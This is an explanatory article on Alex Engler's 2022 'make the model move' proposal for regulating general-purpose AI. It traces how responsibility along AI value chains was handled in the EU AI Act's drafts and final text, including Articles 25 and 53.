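# Alex Engler's "make the model move" proposal for general-purpose AI

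## 2021 to September 2022: responsibility for systems built on another firm's model

"Make the model move" is a proposal for regulating general-purpose AI that Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, published in Tech Policy Press in November 2022. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) argued that a company selling such a model for high-risk uses, such as hiring, should have to give the firm building on it the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. That firm could then carry all the legal responsibility.

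A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. The trained model is stored in a file called the model object, which consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file can run, test and alter the model. The training code and training data are separate, and a buyer of the file does not automatically get them. Many customers never have the file and instead use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends inputs to the developer's servers and receives outputs, and the developer usually charges by volume.

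A firm might sell a CV-screening tool that sends each CV through an API to another company's language model and turns the reply into a score. An employer might buy the tool and use the scores to decide whom to interview. If the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, and most of those gaps were parental leave, the cause might lie in the model's training data, the tool maker's instructions to the model, or the way the employer reads the scores. The tool maker can inspect only its own part of the system and the model's replies.

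Policymakers call such a sequence of organisations an AI value chain. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, had to settle who in the chain is responsible for the tool, and the first draft did so simply.

### The Commission's single provider

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Most duties in the draft concerned high-risk AI systems, meaning safety parts of certain regulated products and systems whose purpose appears on a list of sensitive areas. The list includes employment, so the CV tool counts as high-risk.

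The Commission wanted a "provider" to be responsible for each high-risk system, and defined the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to sell it or put it into use under its own name. In the example, the provider is the tool maker. It would have to manage risks over the tool's whole life and use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". It would also have to write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attacks such as the poisoning of training data. Before the first sale, it would have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The employer, called a "user" in this draft and a "deployer" in later ones, would have fewer duties. It would have to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data,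 keep the logs and watch for malfunctions.

Several of these duties concern things the tool maker has never seen. It cannot check the language model's training data for bias, because the model's developer holds the data. The data standard was strict even for a firm that trained its own model. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), the standard appeared almost impossible to meet in most scenarios, and a number of member states did not want it to be absolute.

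The model's developer was also a provider, because it developed an AI system and sold access to it. But the high-risk duties did not apply to it, because its model had no "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A developer that advertises a model for answering questions and summarising text has not specified a use on the list of sensitive areas. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022), a report for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, concluded that GPAI developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" fall outside the Act's oversight.

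Selling the model object would not have changed this. Under Article 28 of the draft, a firm that made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, or changed its purpose, replaced the original provider. Engler and Renda expected that the retraining a general model needs would count as such a modification, leaving the buyer responsible. The Commission called on third parties in the supply chain to cooperate with providers, but only in a recital, which is part of an EU law's explanatory preamble and creates no duty by itself.

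Engler explained in a Brookings post, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), that the Commission had chosen to regulate risky applications of AI rather than the existence of a model, so a GPAI model stayed outside the rules until somebody used it for an application they covered.

### Two presidencies, two answers

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, and the European Parliament both amend the Commission's drafts. The Council's presidency passes to another country every six months, and the Slovenian and French presidencies took opposite approaches to general-purpose AI.

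The Slovenian presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) on 29 November 2021. Under its new Article 52a, putting a GPAI system on the market did not by itself make the system subject to the Act. According to a new recital, such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Anyone who built a GPAI system, "with or without modifying it", into a product that the Act covered became the provider of that product. The CV firm would therefore be responsible for its tool even though it had not changed the model.

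The presidency had justified this a week earlier in the Council of the EU progress report, on the grounds that the provider of a GPAI system might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied. That reasoning is fair to the developer in the example, which may not know that a customer is screening CVs. But the CV firm has just as little influence over the model, and the Slovenian text gave it only a recital under which GPAI providers "should cooperate, as appropriate".

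Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* treated the text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. Engler and Renda thought it merely spelled out an exemption that the Commission's draft already implied. Their reading is better, because the finished product stayed within the Act and only the model's supplier fell outside it.

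Several member states had meanwhile asked to reconsider how duties should be divided along the value chain. The French presidency responded in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May. The text deleted Article 52a and applied requirements to any GPAI system that might be used as a high-risk system or built into one. The developer would have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to assess its own conformity and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

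Because GPAI had no intended purpose, its developers were to substitute "possible use" in a high-risk system wherever the requirements mentioned an intended purpose. The model's developer and the maker of the CV tool would then both be responsible for the tool, each with its own list of duties.

The French text also turned the Slovenian recital into an obligation that GPAI providers "shall cooperate with and provide the necessary information to" firms that build high-risk systems on their models. It did not require anyone to hand over a model, and the same paragraph protected intellectual property and trade secrets, which a developer would probably take to include its weights and training data.

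Two groups of developers were exempt from the whole article, including the duty to cooperate. The first was small and medium-sized companies, those with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover below €50 million. The second was developers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A CV firm whose supplier was exempt would have been in the same position as under the Slovenian text.

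Engler and Renda objected that almost any GPAI model could end up in some high-risk product, so in practice the duties would reach nearly all of them. They argued that no developer could foresee every use, and that assessing each foreseeable use separately might be impossible. They wanted the Council to tell downstream firms that a model's own assessment would prove nothing about products built on it, such as the CV tool. They also thought developers would have an incentive to sell narrower, task-specific models, because doing so might let them avoid the duties.

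Open-source models raised a further difficulty because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. If it offered the model through an API instead, it could cut off customers it caught misusing it. In his post for Brookings, whose general donors include Google, Engler warned that legal liability would discourage open releases and leave more firms dependent on models behind APIs. The CV firm would then be worse off, because it can examine a model it downloads.

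### The CEPS report of September 2022

Engler and Renda published their report on 30 September 2022, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Their main criticism was that the Act assumed a single provider supplies a system directly to its users. To show how often that assumption fails, they described seven types of value chain, which they had presented at two expert workshops. Restricted access, fine-tuning and integration matter most for GPAI.

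Under restricted access, a company trains a system and sells its use through an application or an API, and the client cannot change it. This causes no trouble for an ordinary product such as commercial facial recognition, because the seller is the provider and the client is a user. With a GPAI model, the client chooses the high-risk purpose, so a client such as the CV firm becomes the provider of a system whose main component it cannot inspect.

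In fine-tuning, a second developer obtains the model object and trains it further on its own data. In the report's example, a second firm retrains a general question-answering chatbot on insurance information. If the CV firm had fine-tuned a general model, it would have been the only provider of the high-risk system. Engler and Renda found that more reasonable because the firm could evaluate and modify the system it was responsible for.

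Integration means combining several systems, often from different developers, into one product. For example, software that monitors students during exams may combine separate models for video, audio, text and keystrokes. If none of the parts was high-risk before they were combined, the firm that combines them is the sole provider. The types were already becoming less distinct, because OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning through its API, which let customers adapt a model without holding a copy of it.

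The report's most important finding, drawn from its typology, is that in several kinds of value chain neither firm can fully evaluate and alter the system as the Act requires. Engler and Renda thought this clearest for software that comes with training code but no data. They were more cautious about GPAI models, saying it was "at times" true under restricted access and potentially true under fine-tuning and integration. Having the model file therefore does not guarantee that a firm can meet the requirements. The file does not contain the training data, and a firm that fine-tunes a badly documented model may still be unable to account for what went into it.

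Engler and Renda compared this with a principle from the economics of law, which they credited to Guido Calabresi, that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to identify a risk and act on it. A GPAI value chain may have no such party. The developer knows how the model works but cannot foresee the risks of each use, while the firm closer to the use can watch for harm but lacks the developer's knowledge of the model. Engler and Renda concluded that the two must share information, but left open whether the market would bring this about or regulators would have to.

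Their first recommendation was to discourage API access for high-risk uses. Through an API, they argued, a firm can hardly attack the model systematically to find its weaknesses, remove parts of it, or alter it beyond some fine-tuning. Volume pricing and request caps also make large-scale testing expensive. In most cases, building a high-risk system this way and meeting the Act's requirements would be very difficult, "and at times functionally impossible", even with the French duties on developers in force. They based this argument on how APIs work, while the Act was still a draft, and the report gives no case of a firm that tried to assess such a system and failed.

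Even so, Engler and Renda did not want a ban. They wanted the Act to make clear to downstream firms how much legal risk they faced, and said lawmakers could then choose from at least two remedies. Lawmakers could require GPAI developers to work with the firms building on their models, both before the conformity assessment and after the product went on sale. Or they could encourage the sale and transfer of the model object, with extensive documentation of the data and the development process, "as a best practice". In his November 2022 article, Engler proposed making this best practice mandatory for high-risk uses.

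The report's second recommendation was for "soft commitments". GPAI developers could adopt a voluntary code of conduct, in proportion to what they could know about later uses when they released a model. Despite the label, the recommendation also includes a requirement that developers state which uses they had envisaged, or even which they considered unsafe. For the CV firm, such a statement would at least show whether the developer had thought about hiring.

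Engler and Renda were firmer on open source. They argued that the Act should exempt anyone who publishes a whole model object under an open-source licence, but not a developer that only offers free use through an API. A firm that built a high-risk product on the published model would have all the provider's duties. They reasoned that the firm could examine the model on its own, although documentation would still help. They doubted that this argument held for models that need massive hardware to run or adapt.

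The remaining advice had less to do with GPAI. The report recommended clearer rules on who counts as the provider. It also supported a proposal from two European Parliament committees under which the employer in the example would have to tell applicants that a high-risk AI system was involved in decisions about them.

Model transfer was easy to miss among all this. Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022), a short notice published the same day, highlighted the voluntary code of conduct and the open-source exemption but did not mention model transfer.

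## November 2022: the case for handing over the model

Six weeks after the CEPS report, Engler built a whole article around the remedy that had been easiest to miss in it. He was replying to the Council's plan, drafted in May, to put duties on GPAI developers. He did not object to regulation as such, but thought that this kind "won't really work". The argument that Engler offered in its place has four premises and a conclusion:

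1. A developer can improve a general model, but good design cannot guarantee that the model will be safe and fair in every product that other firms build on it.
2. The company making a decision with a model should have all the information it needs to examine that model.
3. API access makes many ways of examining a model harder and some impossible, and charging by volume discourages heavy testing.
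4. A developer that wants to sell its model for high-risk uses should therefore have to hand over the model object, with documentation of the data and the training process.
5. The firm that receives them can then bear full responsibility for its product. If the same rule covers every pre-trained model in high-risk use, lawmakers need not define GPAI at all.

The claim about design is the easiest to accept. The same language model might search legal documents, write advertising copy, grade essays or detect toxic speech, and it can fail differently at each. A developer's good work also cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular product. Engler added that the Council's duties would reach models that firms use only for trivial things, such as a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that recommends clothes. These points show that duties on developers are not enough, but such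 duties could still help, since Engler granted that a developer "can broadly improve the function of its model".

### What the CV firm could do with the file

Suppose the CV-screening firm suspects that its tool marks down people who took parental leave. Engler named four things a firm could do if it held the model object.

The firm could create its own metrics. A general benchmark will not measure the difference in score between two CVs that are identical except for a year of leave, so the firm would write thousands of such pairs and calculate the average gap. This needs only the model's replies, so the firm could do it through an API, paying for every CV. With the model file, it would pay only for computing. It could also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible score, which a developer may choose not to reveal through an API. Those probabilities might show a slight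 bias against people who took leave, even if it was too small to change any score.

The firm could also use a second AI model to test the first. The second model would repeatedly rewrite CVs to find changes that move the score for no good reason, such as replacing "parental leave" with "career break". Engler called this "red-teaming or adversarial training", though red-teaming usually means finding failures, and adversarial training means using them to retrain the model. The firm could then try to correct problems that its own pairs had missed.

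Pruning means removing parts of a model. Engineers mostly do it to make the model smaller and cheaper to run, but it can also test what a part does. If the gap between the paired CVs shrinks when the firm removes one part, that part probably contributes to the gap. The firm has to interpret this result carefully, because the same part may also help the model understand dates or job titles. A customer who can only send inputs and receive outputs cannot prune the model.

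Finally, the firm could change the model in almost any other way. It might retrain the model on CVs that experienced recruiters had scored, then run the pairs again to see whether the gap had closed. An API allows fine-tuning at most, and the developer decides what the customer can modify.

For Engler, a large part of the benefit was that the firm could repeat such tests on the finished product without limit. This is a good reason to want the model file, because the unfairness may come from the model and the firm's instructions together, so the firm must test again each time it changes the instructions.

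The tests would not show where the model had picked up its bias, but the documentation would help with that. But Engler did not think documentation could replace having the model itself. He had written for Brookings in August that even a well-documented model behind an API might be much harder to use safely than an open-source one.

### Encouragement or compulsion

Engler wavered between encouraging and requiring developers to hand over their models. He first wanted an AI Act that "encourages" developers to pass on information, including the model. He then wrote that they "should have to transfer" the model for uses in hiring, medicine, education and finance. Two paragraphs later he wrote of "encouraging" them to sell or lease it, and soon after he described the same idea as "requiring" that a model be "in-hand for high-risk use". Most of these statements are consistent if he meant that the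 law should encourage transfers in general and require them for high-risk uses.

Engler's conclusion holds only if model transfer is mandatory. If lawmakers merely encouraged it, some CV firms would keep using APIs, and the law would still have to settle who is responsible for models that those firms cannot examine.

Engler's proposal to require developers to hand over the model file goes well beyond the CEPS report, in which he and Renda had left transfer voluntary. Developers could still offer an API, but they could no longer sell API access alone for high-risk uses. Engler also dropped the report's other remedy, continuing collaboration between the developer and the downstream firm. He referred readers to the report for "more suggestions" without mentioning that his position had changed.

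Engler expected developers to resist, since an API lets them charge continuously and keep tight control of their intellectual property. He did not think this was reason enough for lawmakers to defer to developers on high-stakes uses. He allowed leasing as well as sale, but did not discuss the price or what would stop a customer from passing on the model file.

Engler's wording also lets developers avoid the duty. It applies to those that "want to make their models commercially available" for high-risk uses, so a developer could decline to hand over its model and forbid such uses. The CV firm would then have to find another supplier. That is less of a hardship now than it was in 2022, because the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of models, according to a Stanford report cited in CEPS (2026).

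### Every pre-trained model

Engler extended his case from GPAI to "all models used for high-risk purposes". The CV firm, for example, might buy a narrow model that only picks out job titles and dates. If the seller keeps that model on its own servers, the firm can't examine it any better than it could a general one.

The extension solves a problem in the Council's approach. Lawmakers who regulate GPAI as a category must say where it begins, which Engler and Renda had shown was difficult. They would not generally count a facial recognition model as GPAI, even if both the police and shops used it, because it performs one task. They put Gato, a model from Google's AI company DeepMind that performs 604 tasks, at the other extreme, but even Gato had clear limits. They also could not say at what point a general model adjusted by its developer would become task-specific and perhaps escape the Council's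 duties. Engler's rule does not need that boundary because it depends on what a firm uses the model for, and the Act already had a list of high-risk uses.

The article is less clear about who should receive the model. Engler wrote that "the company that is making the decision" should have the information. In the example, that company is arguably the employer, who chooses whom to interview. Yet he called the recipients "downstream developers", which means the CV firm. If he meant employers, every online hiring tool would have to come with a copy of its model. He more likely meant the CV firm, since he wrote about downstream developers throughout. The employer would then still depend on what the CV firm chose to tell it.

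### Can the recipient bear all the responsibility?

Engler argued that shifting responsibility would benefit developers. Once they had shared the model and its documentation, the downstream firm could "fully bear responsibility" for the results, and regulators would have one company to supervise for each product. This is the weakest step in the argument, and many of the reasons to doubt it come from his own report with Renda.

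Training data is the clearest problem. Engler asked developers only to document their data, so the CV firm still could not check it against the Commission's standards. He could reply that the firm can measure how the finished tool treats applicants, and that this is what matters. Lawmakers could also make the firm responsible only for the data it adds. That would be fair to the firm, but nobody would be responsible for the original data unless the developer was.

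The report's principle of the cheapest cost avoider also weighs against making a single firm responsible. Engler and Renda asked at what stage a risk is easiest to detect and who is best placed to act on it. They thought the answers might differ between value chains, and wanted the division of duties to depend partly on who knew the model best and who chose its data. If a hundred firms build hiring tools on one model that undervalues applicants with career breaks, the developer could correct the fault once, whereas Engler's rule would require each firm to find and correct it separately.

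The best argument for handing over the model is that it changes who can easily avoid harm. A CV-screening firm that has the model and knows how recruiters will use it may be better placed than the developer to catch a bias against parents. Firms that bear the responsibility also have a reason to pay more for sound models, and they can demand guarantees in their contracts. This works well for faults that depend on how the model is used, but for faults shared by all the products built on it, it relies on small firms being able to bargain with very large ones. Engler and Renda reported that some of the pressure to regulate GPAI came from the belief that the original developers would often be tech giants with more resources and knowledge than their customers.

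Hardware is another obstacle. Engler and Renda had noted that some open-source models need a great deal of it, and a firm that buys such a model has the same problem as one that downloads it. The firm could rent computing power, but this might cost more than the API fees that Engler thought would discourage testing. The report's suggestion that smaller firms could rely on third-party audits of large open-source systems is a better answer. But an auditor could also examine a model at the developer's premises, so if the CV firm depends on an auditor, it has less need to hold the model itself.

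Some faults can be properly repaired only by the original developer. The CV firm can retrain a model on its own examples, but a fault rooted in the original training may require training the model again from the start. In his August post for Brookings, Engler had written that developing a single GPAI model might cost "many millions of dollars". And if a developer discovers a fault after the transfer, changing its own copy won't correct its customers' copies.

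Engler could answer that a company can be responsible for a product without being able to repair every part of it. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes that it bought from a supplier, and it can refuse to fit them. The CV firm could likewise choose another model, have people check the affected scores, or keep its tool off the market, and a lease could require the developer to send corrected versions. This is a good answer for faults that the firm finds before it sells the tool, but a weaker one for faults that appear later, when employers are already using the scores and only the developer may know that something is wrong.

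Having the model is therefore a good reason for the CV firm to bear most of the responsibility, but not all of it. The developer should at least have to report faults it finds and supply fixes. That would restore the collaboration that Engler left out of his article.

### Proliferation harms

Engler separated the commercial harms discussed so far from what he called "proliferation harms", which arise because GPAI models exist and are easily available, and people misuse them for purposes other than commercialisation. His examples were non-consensual pornography and other deepfakes, hate speech and harassment, and fake news and disinformation. A hiring tool built on a language model does commercial harm if it marks down parents, whereas somebody who uses the same model to write hundreds of threatening messages does proliferation harm, with no intermediate tool maker for a regulator to hold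 responsible.

He did not think the Council's duties would prevent such misuse either, because people can use even a well-designed model to do harm. They could retrain any language model on posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, or adapt an image generator using pornography and photographs of a particular person. He wrote that no intervention at the level of the model could prevent these harms. He looked instead to content moderation by online platforms and to laws like the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates those platforms.

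Engler conceded that his proposal "does nothing to prevent proliferation harms" and, by encouraging models to move, "probably makes them mildly worse". He gave no estimate to support "mildly". In his favour, a rule limited to firms with high-risk products would put far fewer copies into circulation than open release does, but a single leaked copy could be enough to make a model available to everyone.

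### Engler's later versions

In 2023 Engler softened the proposal and then stopped making it, though he kept much of the reasoning behind it. In *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, which Brookings published early that year, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he still worried that neither the developer nor the downstream firm might understand the finished system. But he now wrote that sharing the model "may be" the best case, and he added a "middle-ground approach" in which developers would let customers test more thoroughly, free or at a reduced price. He also wrote that developers that doubted whether their models were fit for uses such as hiring should say so and restrict those uses in their terms of service.

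Engler also changed his mind about misuse. In his post for Brookings he still divided harms into commercial and malicious, though he acknowledged others in a footnote, such as copyright infringement and the underpayment of people who label harmful data. In November he had ruled out preventing malicious use at the level of the model, but he now thought it might be reasonable to require companies that profit from these models to manage the risk. They could filter the training data, as OpenAI had done to remove violent and sexual images before training its image generator DALL-E 2. They could also screen requests and outputs, and suspend users who repeatedly broke the rules. He expected moderate success at best. Several of these measures work only while the model stays on the company's servers, a reason against transferring it that he did not discuss.

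By April, Engler was describing a case much like the CV firm's. In Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a European developer fine-tunes an American company's language model through an API to analyse job applicants' cover letters. Engler warned that remote access could make it much harder to ensure the system was robust and explainable, as the Act would require, but he did not recommend handing over the model.

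When Engler called for access to models in 2023, he wanted it for regulators. In *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, published by Brookings in June, he supported the European Parliament's plan to let national authorities demand and evaluate trained models. In *Proposing the CASC*, Engler (2023) suggested similar access for US federal agencies, which would be able to subpoena data, code and models. They could also write binding rules for types of algorithm that affect areas such as hiring or housing.

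Those rules would cover vendors as well as the organisations that use their systems, because vendors often play the most important part in designing them. This does not directly contradict the 2022 article, since the vendor of a hiring tool may be the CV firm itself. But if rules should reach whoever shapes the design, it is hard to see why the developer of the underlying model should be exempt.

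The idea that lawmakers need not define GPAI survived best. In a September interview for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*, Engler described his American plan as "truly agnostic to algorithms", meaning it would treat a decades-old decision tree and a new generative model alike if both helped decide who got a job. By October, little remained of the proposal to hand over the model. In Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023), he noted only that developers might privately share proprietary details with clients who wanted to adapt a system for a new purpose.

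## December 2022 to 2024: what reached the AI Act

On 6 December 2022, about a month after Engler's article appeared, the Council adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act without his proposal. It kept the French presidency's proposed duties on GPAI developers but softened them by asking the Commission to specify first, in a separate legal act, how each requirement should apply to general-purpose systems.

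The Council defined GPAI systems as those "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as image or speech recognition, in many contexts. Fortune (2023) reported that critics found the definition too vague and the legal liabilities too heavy for open-source projects. Engler had made both complaints in 2022.

The Council also adopted the French text's requirement that GPAI developers cooperate with firms that built high-risk products on their systems, and its exemption for developers that ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith. The CV firm could therefore ask for information about the model but had no right to the model file. The developer had the same duty whether it sold the file or only API access.

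### Parliament's draft of April 2023

Parliament came closer to Engler's idea. Its negotiators' draft of 14 April 2023, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, defined "foundation models" as AI trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

A new Article 28b would require the developer of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check its datasets for bias, test the model with independent experts, and write documentation that downstream firms could use to comply with the Act. Under paragraph 5, a developer that offered its model through an API would have to keep cooperating with the downstream firm for as long as that firm used the service, unless the developer "transfers the training model" together with "extensive and appropriate information on the datasets and the development process".

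The negotiators almost certainly used "training model" to mean the trained model, because the transfer was supposed to let the downstream firm comply "without further support from the original provider". They also let a developer stop cooperating if it restricted its service so that the downstream firm could comply unaided. It is hard to see how a restriction would help the CV firm test anything, but the negotiators may have had in mind developers that would limit customers to uses requiring no help.

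If this draft had become law, the CV firm's supplier could have chosen between helping the firm for years and handing over the model with its documentation, and the firm could not have insisted on getting the model. Most developers would probably have chosen to help, since they would rather answer a customer's questions than give up control of the weights. Engler wanted to take that choice away from developers that sold models for high-risk uses.

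The draft also differed from Engler's view of responsibility. Handing over the model would have ended the developer's duty to cooperate, but its other duties under Article 28b would have applied however it distributed the model. The CV firm would have been responsible for its hiring tool, and the developer for the model's design, data and testing. This would have avoided the main weakness in Engler's argument, the gap in responsibility for the original training data.

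Another paragraph would have been hard to comply with after a model was transferred. It would have required developers to identify their business customers, obtain a promise of lawful use from each, and check samples of what customers did with the model throughout the model's lifetime. A developer can check samples of use through an API because it receives every request. Once the CV firm runs its own copy, the developer cannot see how the firm uses the model unless the firm reports back.

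The April draft contained a second idea that had also appeared in the CEPS report. Under Article 58(ca), a new EU body, the AI Office, would explain how the Act applied to the "ever evolving typology of AI value chains", and who would be accountable "under the different scenarios". Engler and Renda had called their classification of value chains a typology and its seven types "scenarios". Their fifth recommendation was to clarify who counted as the provider, and what obligations the provider had, "in several of the common business models discussed in the AI value chain typology".

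### From an article to a recital

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), the passage on transfer had moved almost word for word from Article 28b to Recital 60f. There, cooperation "should" rather than "shall" last as long as the API service. The articles on the value chain and on contracts did not include the passage either, so it had no binding force of its own.

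The duty to cooperate stayed in a binding article. Under Article 28(2), a provider whose system another firm turned into a high-risk one had to give that firm technical documentation, "technical access or other assistance". Parliament added a sentence that applied this to foundation models built directly into high-risk systems. The CV firm would therefore have been entitled to this help, but the article did not say how long it must last or that handing over the model would end the duty to provide it. A developer that transferred its model to end its obligations to a customer could have relied only on the recital.

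The European Parliament dropped the customer checks but kept the guidance on value chains. It also kept an article on unfair contracts to help small firms, which have a weak bargaining position. The article would have cancelled unfair terms that a company had imposed on a small business or start-up, including terms that shifted the Act's penalties from one party to the other. For example, a large developer could not have made the CV firm accept all the fines as a condition of the contract.

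Engler had wanted a single rule for every pre-trained model in high-risk use, but Parliament left narrower pre-trained models out of its new category of foundation models because they were easier to interpret and therefore more predictable. If the CV firm bought a model that only picked out job titles, the special duties on foundation models would not have applied to the model's developer, even if the developer kept the model on its own servers.

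### What the final Act requires

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in the second half of 2023. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) described a compromise that merged the two positions on general-purpose models and contained "only very limited obligations". By 6 December the negotiators had a fuller version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which required model developers to document their models for downstream firms. Its duties for developers included no equivalent of Parliament's passage on transfer.

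The passage is not in the final AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689 of June 13, 2024) either. Nothing in the Act's articles or recitals ends a developer's duties because the developer has handed over its model. Recital 97 mentions APIs, downloads and physical copies as ways to put a model on the market, without ranking them. Lawmakers also kept a separate category for GPAI models, which Engler had hoped they could avoid having to define. A recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough to belong to it.

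In place of the model, the Act gives downstream firms several claims to information and help.

**Article 25(2)** covers a firm that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. If the CV firm sells a finished general-purpose chatbot as a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of the high-risk system, and the chatbot's developer stops being the provider of that particular system. The developer must still "closely cooperate", supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and other help that the CV firm can reasonably expect.

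The developer can opt out by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The whole paragraph then ceases to apply, and the developer has no obligation "to hand over the documentation". A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The opt-out resembles the Council's exemption, but the Council explicitly required the developer to act in good faith. Engler's own proposal had a similar gap. In both cases, a CV firm that ignores the restriction bears the responsibility without the developer's help.

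Article 25(2) is also limited to AI systems, and under the Act a model is only a component of a system. If the CV firm builds its own tool on a language model that it uses through an API, it has not changed an existing system. On a literal reading, the firm would then have to rely on the Act's other provisions.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, "technical access" and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but the final Act omits Parliament's proposed ban on unfair terms, so a small CV firm has to negotiate with its supplier without that protection.

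The Act does not define technical access. The term could cover a higher limit on API requests, access to the probabilities behind the model's answers, or supervised tests on the developer's premises. The two companies could even agree on a copy of the model, but the paragraph does not specifically mention one. The April 2023 draft contained both "technical access" and a separate passage on transferring the model, so its drafters evidently thought of these as different things. Only technical access reached the final law.

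Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of GPAI models to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their systems, whether or not those firms plan a high-risk use. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with the Act.

Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate the model. Where applicable, the developer must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type and origin and how the developer selected and prepared it.

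The CV firm might learn from this documentation that the developer trained the model largely on public web pages and filtered them for abusive language. That could suggest where a bias against career breaks came from, but the firm would still have to find the bias through its own tests. Engler had asked for both the model and its documentation, but the Act requires only a version of the documentation.

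The Act's protections for trade secrets limit what developers must share. Article 53 requires documentation "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and Article 25 contains a similar safeguard. A developer would probably treat its model's weights and many details of its training data as trade secrets. The Act does not explain what happens if the CV firm cannot comply without one of these secrets. The firm remains responsible for the tool, so in practice it may have to find another supplier.

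The Act comes closest to model transfer in its treatment of open models. A developer that releases a GPAI model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use, does not have to write the documentation for downstream firms. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. It partly follows Engler and Renda's reasoning that a firm can examine a model it has downloaded. But Engler wanted the documentation to come with the model, whereas under the Act a developer that publishes the model does not have to supply most of that documentation. The CV firm could prune and retrain its copy but could know less about the training data than a paying API customer does, because it would have only the summary of training content that all GPAI developers must publish.

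Lawmakers returned to Article 25 in 2026. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a provisional agreement within Parliament to extend the duties of cooperation to providers of GPAI models and to penalise breaches. This suggests the 2024 wording had not bound those providers clearly enough. The final amendment requires more structured cooperation in contracts and in practice, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

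### How much came from Engler and Renda

Parliament's April 2023 draft credits some passages to numbered amendments by its members, but it cites no outside report. The case that Engler and Renda influenced the text therefore rests on matching words and ideas, not on testimony from its negotiators.

The closest match between Engler and Renda's work and the AI Act is a list with little legal importance. Engler and Renda divided the development of an AI system into seven stages. Recital 60 of the European Parliament's June 2023 position, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists the work that different companies in a value chain may do. Recital 88 of the final Act has a shorter version of that list.

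| Stage | Engler and Renda, 2022 | European Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Yes | No | No |
| Data collection and pre-processing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model testing and evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integration into software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model deployment | Yes | No | No |

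Parliament used five of the seven stages, in the same words and the same order, and four of them reached the Act. The most likely source is Engler and Renda's report on value chains, which a Brussels think tank had published only months before Parliament was writing about the same subject. The separate stage for "model retraining" supports this, since a drafter working from scratch could easily have treated it as part of training. Both texts might instead have copied an older list, because Engler and Renda mention earlier research on typical AI workflows.

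The guidance on value chains is good evidence too. "Typology of AI value chains" is an unusual phrase for legislation, and the task Parliament gave the AI Office closely resembles the report's fifth recommendation. Part of that task survives in Article 66 of the Act, which lets a board of member states' representatives issue opinions on "the evolving typology of AI value chains" and what it means for accountability. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Article 25. These results are modest but easier to connect with the report than the Act's more important duties are.

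The duties to cooperate and share information go back to Recital 60 of the Commission's 2021 draft and the French text of May 2022. Members of Parliament then proposed their own versions on 13 June 2022, more than three months before the CEPS report appeared.

One of these was Amendment 2033, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Tudorache, who later led Parliament's negotiations together with Brando Benifei, wanted the original provider of a high-risk system to "cooperate closely" with a firm that took over as provider, and to give the new provider the information and documents it needed. The April 2023 draft cites this amendment by number at the end of Article 28(2), the forerunner of Article 25(2).

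Similar versions of other phrases in Article 25 appeared just as early. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes a proposal that developers of general-purpose systems give new providers all "essential, relevant and reasonably expected information". The April draft uses the same adjectives, and the Act still includes "reasonably expected". Another amendment of that date, also on Parltrack, would have let a provider specify a supplier's help "by written agreement", the main mechanism in Article 25(4). Engler and Renda may have strengthened support for these duties, but they did not originate them.

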